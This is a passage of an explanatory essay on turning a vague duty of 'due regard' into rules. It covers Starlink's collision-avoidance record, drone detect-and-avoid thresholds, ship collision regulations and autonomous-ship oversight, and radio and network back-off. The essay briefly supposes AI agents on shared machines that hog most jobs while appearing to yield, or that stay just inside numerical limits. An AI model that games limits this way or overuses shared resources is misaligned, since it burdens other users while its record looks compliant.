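Satellite operators can have only a few hours to respond when another satellite changes course. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which announces the company's own tracking system, describes an encounter in late 2025 with a satellite whose operator did not share its plans. Until five hours before the encounter, the two satellites were predicted to pass about 9,000 metres apart. The other satellite then manoeuvred, cutting the predicted distance to about 60 metres. The tracking system, which uses the navigation cameras on Starlink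 satellites to watch nearby objects, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. SpaceX says that waiting for human approval might have prevented such a quick response.

### What SpaceX's figures show

SpaceX (2026) reported to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses Starlink, that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. The older generation made 65,137 of them, or about 36 per satellite per year, and the newer one made 142,015, or about 46. A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times lower than the usual industry threshold of 1 in 10,000. It also moves for some encounters because of the predicted distance, whatever the probability, which should help with the problem in the last row of the table.

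The ten satellites that Starlink avoided most often caused 13,541 manoeuvres, about 6.5% of the total. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid one Chinese satellite, roughly ten times a day.

In most cases where SpaceX coordinated with another operator, the Starlink satellite moved. When another operator's satellite passes through the altitudes where Starlink flies, the two operators usually divide responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision until shortly before the closest approach, when SpaceX takes over. If the other operator does nothing or too little, SpaceX still has time to act. This is explicit coordination, but the operators agree on it once and don't have to talk before every encounter.

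Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months. The thresholds alone could produce much the same figure, even if SpaceX's neighbours are just as willing to give way. If the probability of a collision climbs gradually as an encounter approaches, Starlink will move when the probability passes 3 in 10 million, so it will seldom reach the 1 in 10,000 at which another operator would start preparing to move.

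### How many collisions the threshold prevents

The number of manoeuvres is not enough to work out how many collisions they prevented, because that also depends on the average collision probability before each move, which SpaceX does not report. As a rough estimate, the expected number of collisions avoided is 207,152 times that average probability. This assumes that each manoeuvre dealt with a separate encounter, that the calculated probabilities were right, that each move removed the whole risk, and that the other satellite would have stayed on course.

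| Average probability before the manoeuvre | Expected collisions avoided in six months |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10 million | 0.06 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 |

If every encounter sat exactly at the threshold, as in the top row, the manoeuvres avoided about one collision every eight years. The real average would have to be higher if probability triggered every manoeuvre. But those triggered by distance may have involved lower probabilities, so the top row isn't a strict minimum. The bottom row is almost certainly too high, because mild encounters are far more common than severe ones.

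To estimate roughly what the stricter threshold adds, suppose also that encounters become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in collision probability, up to a maximum of 1 in 100. The 207,152 manoeuvres would then have avoided about 0.65 collisions in six months. Only about 600 of them would have been for encounters above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, and these would account for 0.29 of the 0.65. The remaining 206,500 or so would account for 0.36. On this assumption, SpaceX's stricter threshold more than doubles the number of collisions avoided but requires over 300 times as many manoeuvres.

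That can still be a sensible trade-off under due regard. SpaceX bears most of the burden of the extra moves, in fuel and interrupted service. A collision would scatter debris across orbits that everyone uses, so the harm to others would be far larger than the loss of two satellites. An operator that counted only its own losses would probably choose a less cautious threshold.

Critics question how accurate the collision probabilities are and how much risk the manoeuvres remove. In Pultarova (2026), *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says that air drag changes unpredictably and makes the probabilities highly inaccurate, so satellites often end up "dodging ghosts". Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, argues that each manoeuvre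 leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which adds up over a million manoeuvres. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027.

Lewis's figure is probably too high as an average, since it exceeds the risk at which Starlink starts to manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre instead left a risk of 3 in 10 million, a million manoeuvres would leave 0.3 expected collisions, or about a 26% chance of at least one. This still supports Lewis's argument that a fleet can be very careful in each encounter and yet face a substantial total risk because there are so many encounters.

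### Giving way depends on shared flight paths

To give way sensibly, an operator needs the other satellite's ephemeris, which lists its predicted positions. Without it, the operator may dodge a satellite that was about to move anyway, or move into that satellite's new path. Publishing an ephemeris also partly substitutes for consultation, because other operators, including ones the publisher has never heard of, can see what it intends without having to reply.

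SpaceX publishes its own flight paths every hour. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) gives the company's figures from October. Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites during 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight-path data. Other satellites manoeuvred unannounced within four hours of a close approach about 164,000 times in six months, or about 900 times a day.

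Poor data can be as bad as none. In its filing, SpaceX complains of operators that stop uploading ephemerides for long periods or share them only just before a planned manoeuvre. Some ephemerides contain physically implausible paths. Others understate their uncertainty, which can make a dangerous approach look safe. In the example with the two satellites, the risk almost disappears at 50 metres of uncertainty but is high enough at 100 metres to require a manoeuvre.

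Political rivalry partly explains why some operators do not share information. At a congress in October 2026, SpaceX's Starlink chief, Michael Nicolls, showed a chart of these operators. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but that the chart also included some American, European and Japanese operators. Nicolls had already complained in December 2025, after a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite (IBTimes UK, *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space*). Yet two months earlier, China and NASA had cooperated to avoid a collision for the first time. Sayers notes that neither side disclosed more than it had to, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on a narrow safety problem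 without much general trust.

SpaceX tries to encourage other operators to share their flight data, which it has no authority to require. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* describes a free service that checks an operator's flight paths against others' and usually returns the results in under a minute. Operators that submit their own ephemerides also receive warnings based on Stargaze's observations. However, the arrangement makes SpaceX's competitors depend on SpaceX for safety information.

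Nearly all these figures come from SpaceX, which has an interest in appearing careful and in seeing regulators impose the same demands on its rivals. Few other operators have to report their manoeuvres, so SpaceX says it can't compare its manoeuvre rate with the rest of the industry's. The figures describe Starlink's behaviour fairly well, but they are weak evidence that it shows more regard than others do. A small operator that manoeuvres twice a year may be just as careful but meet fewer satellites.

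### Whether a probability is enough to act on

In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (2026), Burak Oktenli objects to automated avoidance treating a probability estimate as an order to move, not to how often SpaceX moves its satellites. The probability leaves out the effects of the manoeuvre itself, which uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and may surprise another operator. Two encounters with the same probability can deserve different responses if one involves astronauts, old data, or a satellite that is nearly out of fuel. In terms of the Chagos factors, a threshold accounts for how badly things might go for the other party but not for what each side's activity is worth.

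Oktenli proposes separating three layers of the system. The evidence layer estimates where the objects will be and how uncertain those estimates are. The decision layer compares the options, including their drawbacks and the risk that would remain after each. The authority layer determines which manoeuvres the system may start by itself, under what conditions, and who can overrule it. When one threshold does all three jobs, a setting an engineer chose months earlier becomes a policy for moving thousands of satellites, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should.

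Oktenli accepts that requiring a person to approve each move could be dangerous at orbital speeds, and would let a system make small, reversible adjustments within limits set in advance. Larger moves, or ones where another operator's intentions are unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or fresh approval. The system's authority should also shrink as its information gets worse. When data are old, models disagree or a communication channel fails, the system may keep watching, ask for new observations, or carry out the safest response already authorised for such conditions.

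The encounter in late 2025 is a hard test for this last idea. The other satellite had moved without notice, so the evidence had just become unreliable, and only five hours were left. A system that lost its authority at that moment might have done nothing. Oktenli would have to answer that an avoidance move was already on the authorised list. With a good list, the scheme would have allowed what Starlink did. The practical disagreement is therefore about who writes the list and whether it explicitly covers bad data. Oktenli's position is stronger here, because a threshold alone handles very uncertain data badly.

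Oktenli also worries about fleets that react to each other. Suppose a satellite in fleet A climbs to avoid a piece of debris. Fleet B's conjunction forecasts use that satellite's old path, so they are wrong until fleet B receives the new one. In the meantime, a satellite in fleet B may have moved into the space that fleet A's satellite is now entering. One of them has to move again, which can create new conjunctions with a third fleet. Each system has reduced the risk it detected, but the total risk may have risen. Oktenli does not claim that such a cascade is inevitable, and the filings don't report how often one avoidance manoeuvre leads to another.

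Oktenli suggests a common vocabulary for messages, without a single global threshold. A message should state whether it contains an observation, an estimate or a recommendation, and operators should record who has accepted responsibility for moving, for what period, and when that arrangement ends. SpaceX's division of responsibility by time already does some of this for pairs of operators. With such a record, the Chinese station's operators would have known in 2021 whether the Starlink satellite was going to move.

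### Yielding in an orbit one has helped to fill

SpaceX nearly always gives way, which appears to make it a model of due regard. It moves its satellites at its own expense, even at collision risks that others would ignore, and agrees to move when it can't reach the other operator. It also takes some care before encounters arise, by releasing new satellites at about 300 km, where there is little other traffic, and by removing satellites it expects to become unreliable from orbit before they fail.

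But SpaceX also creates many of the encounters. By Sayers' count, more than 11,000 of the roughly 18,000 satellite payloads in orbit are active Starlink satellites. According to Pultarova, Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites in 2024 to more than 10,000 by June 2026, while the number of other working satellites rose from about 4,000 to 6,000. The number of possible pairings between a Starlink satellite and another operator's satellite therefore rose from about 24 million to about 60 million. Most of these pairs never come near each other, but their growth helps explain why encounters increase faster than the number of satellites. Starlink's manoeuvres more than tripled over a similar period, although a stricter threshold may account for part of the increase.

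Other operators bear some of the resulting burden. They have to watch for Starlink satellites, keep staff or software ready, and take responsibility for early avoidance when they pass through. In 2021 China's space station moved twice to avoid Starlink satellites. Newcomers may lose the most. Lewis argues that the only safe way to run several large constellations is to keep their orbits apart, so once one company has filled an altitude, nobody else can safely put a constellation there, however carefully that company operates. SpaceX has applied to expand its fleet to 100,000 satellites.

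None of this shows that SpaceX or the United States has breached Article IX. The treaty guarantees freedom of use, and every satellite burdens the others to some extent. Rivals that keep their flight paths secret also make collisions harder to avoid than necessary. But Article IX applies to "all their activities", including decisions about how many satellites to launch and where to put them, so good conduct in each encounter isn't enough to fulfill the duty.

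Judging the fleet as a whole would require comparing the resources other operators put into avoidance now with what they would need if Starlink were absent. Nobody publishes the second figure, the *solo baseline*. The number of manoeuvres is a poor substitute because it rises both when an operator becomes more careful and when the operator adds to the crowding. Sgobba's proposal would help somewhat by requiring companies to tell regulators before launch how many avoidance manoeuvres a planned constellation will need each year, and to show that its satellites have the fuel and automation to make them.

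The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent on a shared machine. If it pauses whenever one of its jobs is about to disrupt someone else's, it can have an excellent record of giving way while running most of the jobs on the machine, so its designer also has to limit how many jobs it starts.

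## Turning a vague duty into rules for ships and aircraft

A machine can't act on the words "due regard" until somebody decides what it should measure. Engineers who build unmanned aircraft and ships have had to decide this because the duties of human pilots and captains still apply when nobody is on board. They have replaced some of the human judgement with numbers that an examiner can check, but other parts have no numerical equivalent so far.

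### Military aircraft and five conditions

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, exempts state aircraft, such as military and police planes, from most of its rules. In exchange, Article 3(d) requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write regulations for their state aircraft.

The United States has turned this into a checklist in the Department of Defense's *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015), also known as Instruction 4540.01. Military aircraft in international airspace must follow civil flight procedures when that is practical and compatible with the mission. When it is not, as on some classified missions or in carrier operations, the aircraft's commander must meet at least one of five conditions:

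- The aircraft flies in weather clear enough to see other traffic. If it is unmanned, its commander or an observer must also watch the surrounding airspace directly and continuously.
- The aircraft flies temporarily in poorer visibility because the operation requires it, and the commander judges the risk to others acceptable.
- A facility on the surface or in the air keeps the aircraft under continuous surveillance and stays in contact with it.
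- A crewed aircraft carries radar good enough to keep it apart from others.
- An unmanned aircraft carries a certified system that does the same.

Most of these conditions concern whether a person or instrument can detect other traffic, which suits an obligation of conduct, and none sets a minimum distance. An inspector can check afterwards whether the radar worked or the surveillance lapsed. The exception for poor visibility is harder to check because it depends on the commander's judgement, although the commander must use all available information and keep such flying as short as possible. The instruction also lets senior officials approve other ways of showing due regard.

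### Why "well clear" had no numbers

Civil pilots in the United States have a similar duty to see and avoid other aircraft, and to stay "well clear" of any that have the right of way. The regulations don't specify a distance, so pilots look out the window and judge what distance is safe given the speeds, the weather and the type of aircraft.

*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) describes a way to judge whether an aircraft has yielded enough by how its actions affect the other pilot. An aircraft with the right of way should not need to manoeuvre to stay safe. If it has to manoeuvre to avoid an imminent collision, the other aircraft did not yield enough.

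This test works after the event, but a drone must determine beforehand when to turn. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015) therefore argue in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* that a *detect-and-avoid system*, the sensors and software that replace the pilot's eyes, needs a quantitative definition of "well clear".

### The definition and one encounter

The definition for larger drones comes from RTCA, a US body that writes standards for aviation electronics. The current edition is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). Away from airports, and for intruders that broadcast their position, a drone is no longer well clear when all three parts of this condition hold at once:

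(0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 seconds, or r ≤ 4,000 feet) and m ≤ 4,000 feet and h ≤ 450 feet

Here r is the current horizontal distance between the two aircraft, m is how close they will come horizontally if neither turns, and h is the difference in height. The symbol τ (tau) stands for an adjusted estimate of the time left:

τ = (r² − 4,000²) / (r × closing speed)

The closing speed is the rate at which r shrinks. Dividing distance by closing speed would overstate the safety of two aircraft drifting together slowly. At 1,000 feet apart and closing at 1 foot per second, they would seem to have over 16 minutes before colliding. The adjusted formula measures roughly the time until they are 4,000 feet apart, and the condition r ≤ 4,000 feet covers aircraft that are already closer.

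In a hypothetical encounter, a drone and a small plane approach each other at a relative speed of 400 feet per second, or about 237 knots. The plane is 300 feet higher, and they will pass 2,000 feet apart horizontally if neither turns.

| Time before closest approach | Horizontal distance | τ | Well clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 24,100 ft | 59 s | Yes |
| 40 s | 16,100 ft | 38 s | Yes |
| 37 s | 14,900 ft | 35 s | No |
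| 30 s | 12,200 ft | 28 s | No |

The limits on height and miss distance are already broken, so the loss of well clear begins when the time limit is broken too. The drone can prevent this by turning until the predicted miss distance exceeds 4,000 feet, or by descending a little more than 150 feet. In an early version of the standard, the drone's remote pilot receives an alert to avoid the traffic 55 seconds before the loss of well clear and an urgent warning at 25 seconds. The first alert in this encounter would come about 92 seconds before the closest approach, when the plane is six nautical miles away.

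A small drone's sensors may be unable to detect a plane at that distance if the plane does not broadcast its position. For such planes, engineers developed a simpler definition that has no time limit and uses a cylinder around the drone, with a radius of 2,200 feet and extending 450 feet above and below it. In the same encounter, the plane would enter the cylinder about 2 seconds before the closest approach instead of 37. The legal phrase now has a different meaning because the drone has different sensors, even though the pilots and the danger are the same.

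### How engineers chose the numbers

Engineers chose the boundaries mainly by simulation. They generated large numbers of encounters from statistical models of real air traffic, and estimated how often aircraft that crossed a proposed boundary would nearly collide if neither manoeuvred. The boundary had to be large enough to keep this risk low, but small enough to avoid setting off alerts for harmless traffic.

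When researchers compared four definitions for intruders that do not broadcast, all were about equally safe, but one without a time limit produced a better pattern of alerts. The height limit of 450 feet fits existing traffic in US airspace, where planes flying by sight and planes flying by instruments often cruise 500 feet apart in height. A limit of 500 feet would have turned many routine passes into violations.

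For small drones, Askelson and Cathey's *Small UAS Detect and Avoid Requirements* (2017) drew on a panel of scientists and simulations of encounters between drones and crewed aircraft. The current standard is ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), which covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots in lower-risk airspace. Meeting the standard achieves the "safety intent" of the duty to see and avoid, but it is presented as only one way to comply.

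The standard assumes that a drone meets a small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. If traffic grew, the total risk could rise even though every drone still met the standard. The standard also includes a measure of collision risk between two drones but leaves the required values for later. Drones therefore have numerical duties towards crewed aircraft but not yet towards each other, and AI agents that mostly share resources with other agents would face the same gap.

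Another weakness is that the definition treats positions as exact. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) points out that it needs extending to allow for position errors. If the measured distance can be wrong by 300 feet, a drone that plans to pass 4,100 feet away may pass at only 3,800.

### Fixed rules and open standards at sea

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which states agreed in 1972. When two power-driven ships risk colliding, fixed rules determine who gives way. A ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it. Two ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way. The *give-way vessel* must change course noticeably, while the *stand-on vessel* keeps its course and speed so that the other can predict where it will be.

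Two captains guided only by due regard could both turn, and turn towards each other, much as the Chinese space station and a Starlink satellite seem to have moved at around the same time in 2021. The COLREGs specify in advance which ship moves, so the captains do not have to talk.

The regulations set open-ended standards for how and when to act. The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action", in "ample time" and with good seamanship. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that Rule 2(b) requires "due regard" to all dangers and special circumstances, and that these may justify departing from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Rule 17(b) requires the stand-on vessel to act if the give-way vessel does too little.

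*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. The review adds that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, which makes the regulations hard to program.

Researchers have supplied their own numbers for the give-way rules. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the rules written in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The numbers come from expert knowledge of open-sea navigation.

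| Idea in the regulations | Version a computer can check |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | For at least 60 seconds, the ships are on course to pass within 1,800 metres of each other, and could do so in about seven minutes |
| Early action | The give-way vessel turns within the next 75 seconds |
| Substantial action | It turns by at least 20 degrees |
| Keeping clear | Within 150 seconds, the ships are no longer on course to pass within 1,800 metres |
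| Good seamanship | None |

Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both at 10 metres per second. Each is 4,000 metres from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 400 seconds. A has B ahead on its starboard side, so A must give way.

After 60 seconds the ships are about 4,800 metres apart and the rule takes effect. If A immediately turns 20 degrees to starboard, it meets the requirement for a substantial turn but would pass only about 835 metres from B. It needs to turn about 44 degrees to pass behind B with 1,800 metres of clearance. If A waits the full 75 seconds before turning, it needs to turn about 57 degrees. These figures ignore the time a ship takes to turn. An examiner who checked only for a 20-degree turn would approve a ship that was still going to pass too close, so the formula must also check the passing distance.

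### Training ships to comply

Developers can program such rules directly or train a ship's controller to follow them. *Sim2Sea* (2026) reports that directly programmed systems are easy to interpret but struggle in crowded waters. A controller trained by *reinforcement learning* tries actions in simulation and learns from rewards and penalties. Müller and colleagues reward their simulated ship for reaching its destination and penalise it for breaking the give-way rules or getting too close to the other ship.

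Random traffic gives the controller little practice with difficult encounters, which are rare. Müller and colleagues therefore add a search program that steers the other ship. It looks for movements that follow the rules but make the controller break one. It adds these failures to a pool of training scenarios, then continues searching against the improved controller. The team tried three search methods and compared the resulting controllers with one trained on random traffic.

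| Result | Trained on random traffic | Trained with the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Complied in random tests, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Complied in random tests when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Complied in hard tests when a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Reached the destination in random tests | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

The ordinary controller's 95.7% compliance rate is misleading because no encounter triggered a rule in 79% of its runs, and each of those runs counted as compliant. Similarly, an AI agent that usually has a machine to itself could have a nearly perfect record of consideration for others even if it never had to accommodate anyone.

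The search program clearly improves compliance, but the ship reaches its destination much less often. Part of this drop may come from the training settings, which the team tuned for the ordinary controller. Some drop is expected, though, because a ship that gives way properly has to take detours.

Even the better controllers broke a rule in about a tenth of the ordinary encounters where one applied, and in more than a quarter of the hard ones. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard that takes over when the controller's proposed action would break a rule. Monitoring during the voyage could also help. *Staying on Spec* (2026) checks compliance in real time. It uses data to estimate all the positions the other ship could reach, rather than relying on a single prediction.

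The tests also cover only part of the regulations. Each one involves two ships and covers only the trained ship's duty to give way, so none of them tests when a stand-on vessel should stop waiting and act.

### When three ships meet

The COLREGs set duties between pairs of ships, and these can conflict when a third ship arrives. For example, a ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also turn if a third ship is crossing from starboard, and the regulations do not specify which duty takes priority.

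Lercher and colleagues rank the duties only as far as the law does. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by giving way and standing on, with neither of these ranked above the other. Each ship's own goals, such as a short route, come last and cannot compensate for breaking a duty. The software then looks for routes that form a Nash equilibrium, with each ship comparing outcomes by its own ranking instead of by a points total.

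The method was tested in seven simulated encounters with two to four ships. No ships collided, and the software could explain every breach of a rule. In one encounter, three ships approached in a triangle, and each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on (keep its course and speed) for the other. All three turned to starboard, breaching their duty to stand on. The audit classed these breaches as *forced*, meaning no ship could have reduced its own breach by changing course without doing worse on a duty of higher or unranked priority.

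This test is lenient because it doesn't rank giving way and standing on, so even a slight loss on one can excuse a large breach of the other. Regulators can tighten it by adding priorities, and Lercher and colleagues prove that doing so never makes an illegal outcome legal. In a triangle of ships that included a fishing vessel, 92 equilibria were legal at first. Adding the COLREGs' hierarchy of vessel types made 42 of them illegal. In all 42, a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

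The team also made one ship head straight for its destination at full speed, whatever the law required. An auditor who knew only the routes and the legal duties could identify the offender in three of four cases. In the fourth, the straight course happened to be legal because that ship had only stand-on duties. The auditor could not tell from a ship's actions whether it had considered the others.

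The method is less suited to ships that cannot communicate, because it requires ships to agree on routes by exchanging proposals before the encounter begins. In the triangle, the protocol that always finds the best equilibrium needed 159 messages, while a faster one needed about 11 but could lead to a worse outcome.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first global rules for autonomous ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more.

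An autonomous ship must comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships. Its navigation system must assess the risk and make "timely" decisions to change course or speed. Avoiding one collision must not create an intolerable risk to the ship itself, to other ships or to the marine environment. This rule addresses the knock-on effects that Oktenli fears among satellite fleets. The code gives no distances, angles or times for these requirements. Builders must instead agree on evaluation criteria with the government that certifies the ship, and aim for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

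The requirements for human oversight are more specific. Every ship must have a human master, who may work from a control centre on land and must have the means to intervene. The controls for overriding the navigation system must be simple, independent of that system and immediately effective. The ship must also keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions.

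Working from a draft of the code, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction between defining a function as autonomous and requiring human control over it. The two can be partly reconciled under the definition, because a system can decide on its own while a person supervises it. But supervision takes time, and the code gives operators "ample time" to understand a situation and take over without specifying how long that is. In the crossing encounter, A has 75 seconds to start its turn once the rule takes effect, and a master watching several ships might need all 75 to work out what is happening.

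da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, calls this a "capability gap", in which somebody is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time or means to control it. He also points out that the code does not settle legal liability. He wants the trial period to examine near misses and failed attempts to intervene, which may reveal more than a count of safe voyages.

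IMO plans to develop a framework for collecting this experience in December 2026. Its timetable in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) is to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. However, DNV, a company that certifies ships, reports in its summary *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that the trial period need not finish before the code is adopted. Governments could therefore make the code binding before they know whether remote masters can intervene in time.

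### Choosing between a line and a standard

With a numerical threshold for a machine's behavior, the designer knows what to build, two examiners will reach the same verdict, and a simulator can score millions of encounters without human judgment. Researchers can then search for failures as Müller and colleagues did.

But a system that can save fuel or time by staying as close to the limit as possible has an incentive to do so. If a shorter route passes a plane at 4,001 feet, a drone that avoids only violations will take it. One such pass is hardly more dangerous than one at 4,100 feet. If thousands of drones do the same, though, close but legal passes may become much more common than the risk models assumed, because engineers based those models on traffic in which nobody was aiming for the limit.

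A fixed limit, like a satellite's collision threshold, also doesn't account for the value of each side's activity. The 4,000-foot limit is the same whether the drone is carrying blood to a hospital or taking photographs, and whether a detour would take ten seconds or ten minutes. An open standard can allow for these differences and for surprises, such as a ship on fire or a third vessel that breaks the pattern of give-way and stand-on.

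At sea, conduct is usually judged against an open-ended standard only after an accident, when maritime lawyers use the COLREGs to apportion blame, as BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems* mentions. A court can spend months on one collision, but training a controller requires a verdict on every encounter. Its trainers must therefore settle for numerical criteria, or for a faster judge whose verdicts also need checking.

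Shipping and aviation both keep the general duty in force and use numerical rules for the parts they can measure. Rule 2 of the COLREGs can require a captain to depart from the fixed rules, so following them is not always a defence. Using both seems better than relying on either alone, provided nobody mistakes the numerical rules for the whole duty. On a shared computer, a limit on jobs could catch gross overuse automatically, and a person could review a sample of the nights when an agent came close to the limit.

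Aviation's right-of-way test is another check, and it is harder to exploit. It is based on whether the other party had to manoeuvre, so it can catch a drone that stays outside every numerical limit but still forces planes to turn. The equivalent for AI agents would be whether other users had to delay or shrink their jobs. This requires data from those users, and a user who overreacts could make a considerate agent look bad.

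## Holding back on radio channels, network links and websites

Radios and networked computers have shared resources without direct coordination for about half a century. Engineers gave each machine a rule for *back-off*, which means reducing or delaying its own use after sensing that a resource is busy. The machines don't need to identify each other. The rule has worked fairly well on radio channels and network links, but a similar custom for programs that read websites has become harder to maintain as AI companies collect more data.

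### Waiting for a quiet channel

*Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks*, a 2021 paper, divides the fully distributed ways of sharing a radio channel into two families. In ALOHA, a radio transmits whenever it has data, and tries again after a random delay if no confirmation arrives. In carrier sensing, it listens first. Wi-Fi uses carrier sensing, in four steps:

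1. A radio with data to send listens to the channel. If the channel is busy, the radio waits until it is free.
2. It picks a random number of short time slots, at first from a range of 16, and counts down. If another radio starts transmitting, it pauses the countdown until the channel is free again.
3. At zero it transmits, and the receiver answers with a short acknowledgement.
4. If no acknowledgement arrives, the radio assumes there was a collision, doubles the range and tries again. The range can grow to 1,024 slots and returns to 16 after a success.

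The wait has to be random because all the waiting radios notice at the same moment that the channel is free, so with the same fixed delay they would collide every time. Doubling the range of possible waits after each collision adjusts the wait to the number of waiting radios. When they all draw from the same range, a collision on the next transmission is more likely with more radios and less likely with a wider range.

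| Range of slots | Collision chance, two radios | Collision chance, ten radios |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6% | 28% |
| 32 | 3% | 15% |
| 64 | 2% | 8% |
| 128 | 1% | 4% |

Repeated collisions suggest that many radios are using the channel, so a radio can leave room for the others without counting them. But a radio that has just collided picks its waiting time from a wider range than one that has just succeeded, so the one that succeeded tends to succeed again. *Tournament MAC with Constant Size Congestion Window for WLAN* (2007) compared how evenly stations shared 10,000 successful transmissions under several methods. The sharing was most even under the paper's own method, which keeps the range constant.

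### The hidden node problem

A radio that listens before transmitting detects only the signals that reach it, but collisions happen at the receiver. Suppose a laptop and a phone are on opposite sides of a router, both within range of it but out of range of each other. While the phone transmits, the laptop detects nothing and transmits too, so the router may be unable to decode either message. Engineers call this the *hidden node problem*.

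In an invented example, the phone sends 100 messages per second at random moments, each lasting 2 milliseconds, so it occupies the channel about 20% of the time. A 2-millisecond message from the laptop collides if the phone starts sending within 2 milliseconds before or after the laptop does. That happens about 33% of the time, even though the laptop always listens first.

Wi-Fi has an optional remedy in which the laptop sends a short request and the router answers with a clearance that includes how long the transmission will take. The phone can detect the router's answer, so it stays silent for that time. The exchange uses some of the channel's capacity, and it fails if the phone can't decode the answer. Radios also make the opposite mistake of holding back for a nearby transmission whose receiver is too far away for them to disturb.

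An AI agent that judges a server's load only by how quickly its own requests return likewise can't tell whether other users are waiting, because the server may give the agent's requests priority.

### Sharing with a different kind of radio

Sharing is harder between systems with different rules. In the mid-2010s, mobile phone companies began planning to use the 5 GHz band, where Wi-Fi already operated without licences. A cellular base station normally has its frequencies to itself and schedules every transmission, so it doesn't need to listen for other traffic first. Wi-Fi radios wait for a gap before transmitting, so a nearby base station could leave them few chances to send.

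Engineers developed two solutions. In one, the cellular system switches itself on and off, leaving longer gaps when it detects more Wi-Fi traffic. In the other, it listens and waits a random time before transmitting, much as Wi-Fi does. Even then, cellular and Wi-Fi radios can use different thresholds for a busy channel. A Wi-Fi radio typically defers to another Wi-Fi signal at about a hundredth of the power needed for it to defer to an unfamiliar signal. Both systems can therefore follow their own rules and still defer less to each other than to signals of their own type.

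Radios can also learn when to transmit. *Non-Uniform Time-Step Deep Q-Network for Carrier-Sense Multiple Access in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2019) applies reinforcement learning to networks that have no information about each other's transmission rules. Its model comes from the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

In the final phase, five teams shared the spectrum in each match. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* (2020), written by a competitor, explains that to win, a team had to deliver its own traffic within limits on delay and speed while keeping the other teams above set thresholds. This comes close to due regard, because a team could pursue its own success but had to leave its rivals enough to function.

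The challenge is weak evidence about sharing without communicating, though, because the teams had a separate network for reporting which frequencies they used, where their radios were and how strongly they transmitted. The teams in first and third place even elected a leader to manage access, which fails if the leader is jammed or loses its connection.

### How halving evens out two flows

On the internet, data travel in small packets, and a *flow* is the stream of packets from one connection. When the flows on a link exceed its capacity, packets wait in a queue, and once the queue is full the router discards new arrivals. APNIC's *Congestion control algorithms are not fair* (2022) explains that there are too many flows for a central body to assign each one a rate. Instead, the computers at each end of a connection set their own rates by following a *congestion control algorithm*, which treats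 lost packets and delays as signs of congestion.

The classic rule is *additive increase and multiplicative decrease*. A sender adds a fixed amount to its rate every round trip, the time a packet takes to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. When the sender loses a packet, it halves its rate.

Suppose two flows share a link that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps). Flow A starts at 80 and flow B at 20. Each adds 1 Mbps per round trip, and both lose a packet whenever the link is full.

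| Moment | Flow A | Flow B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After the first halving | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 25 round trips later, link full | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| After the second halving | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 25 round trips later, link full | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| After the third halving | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
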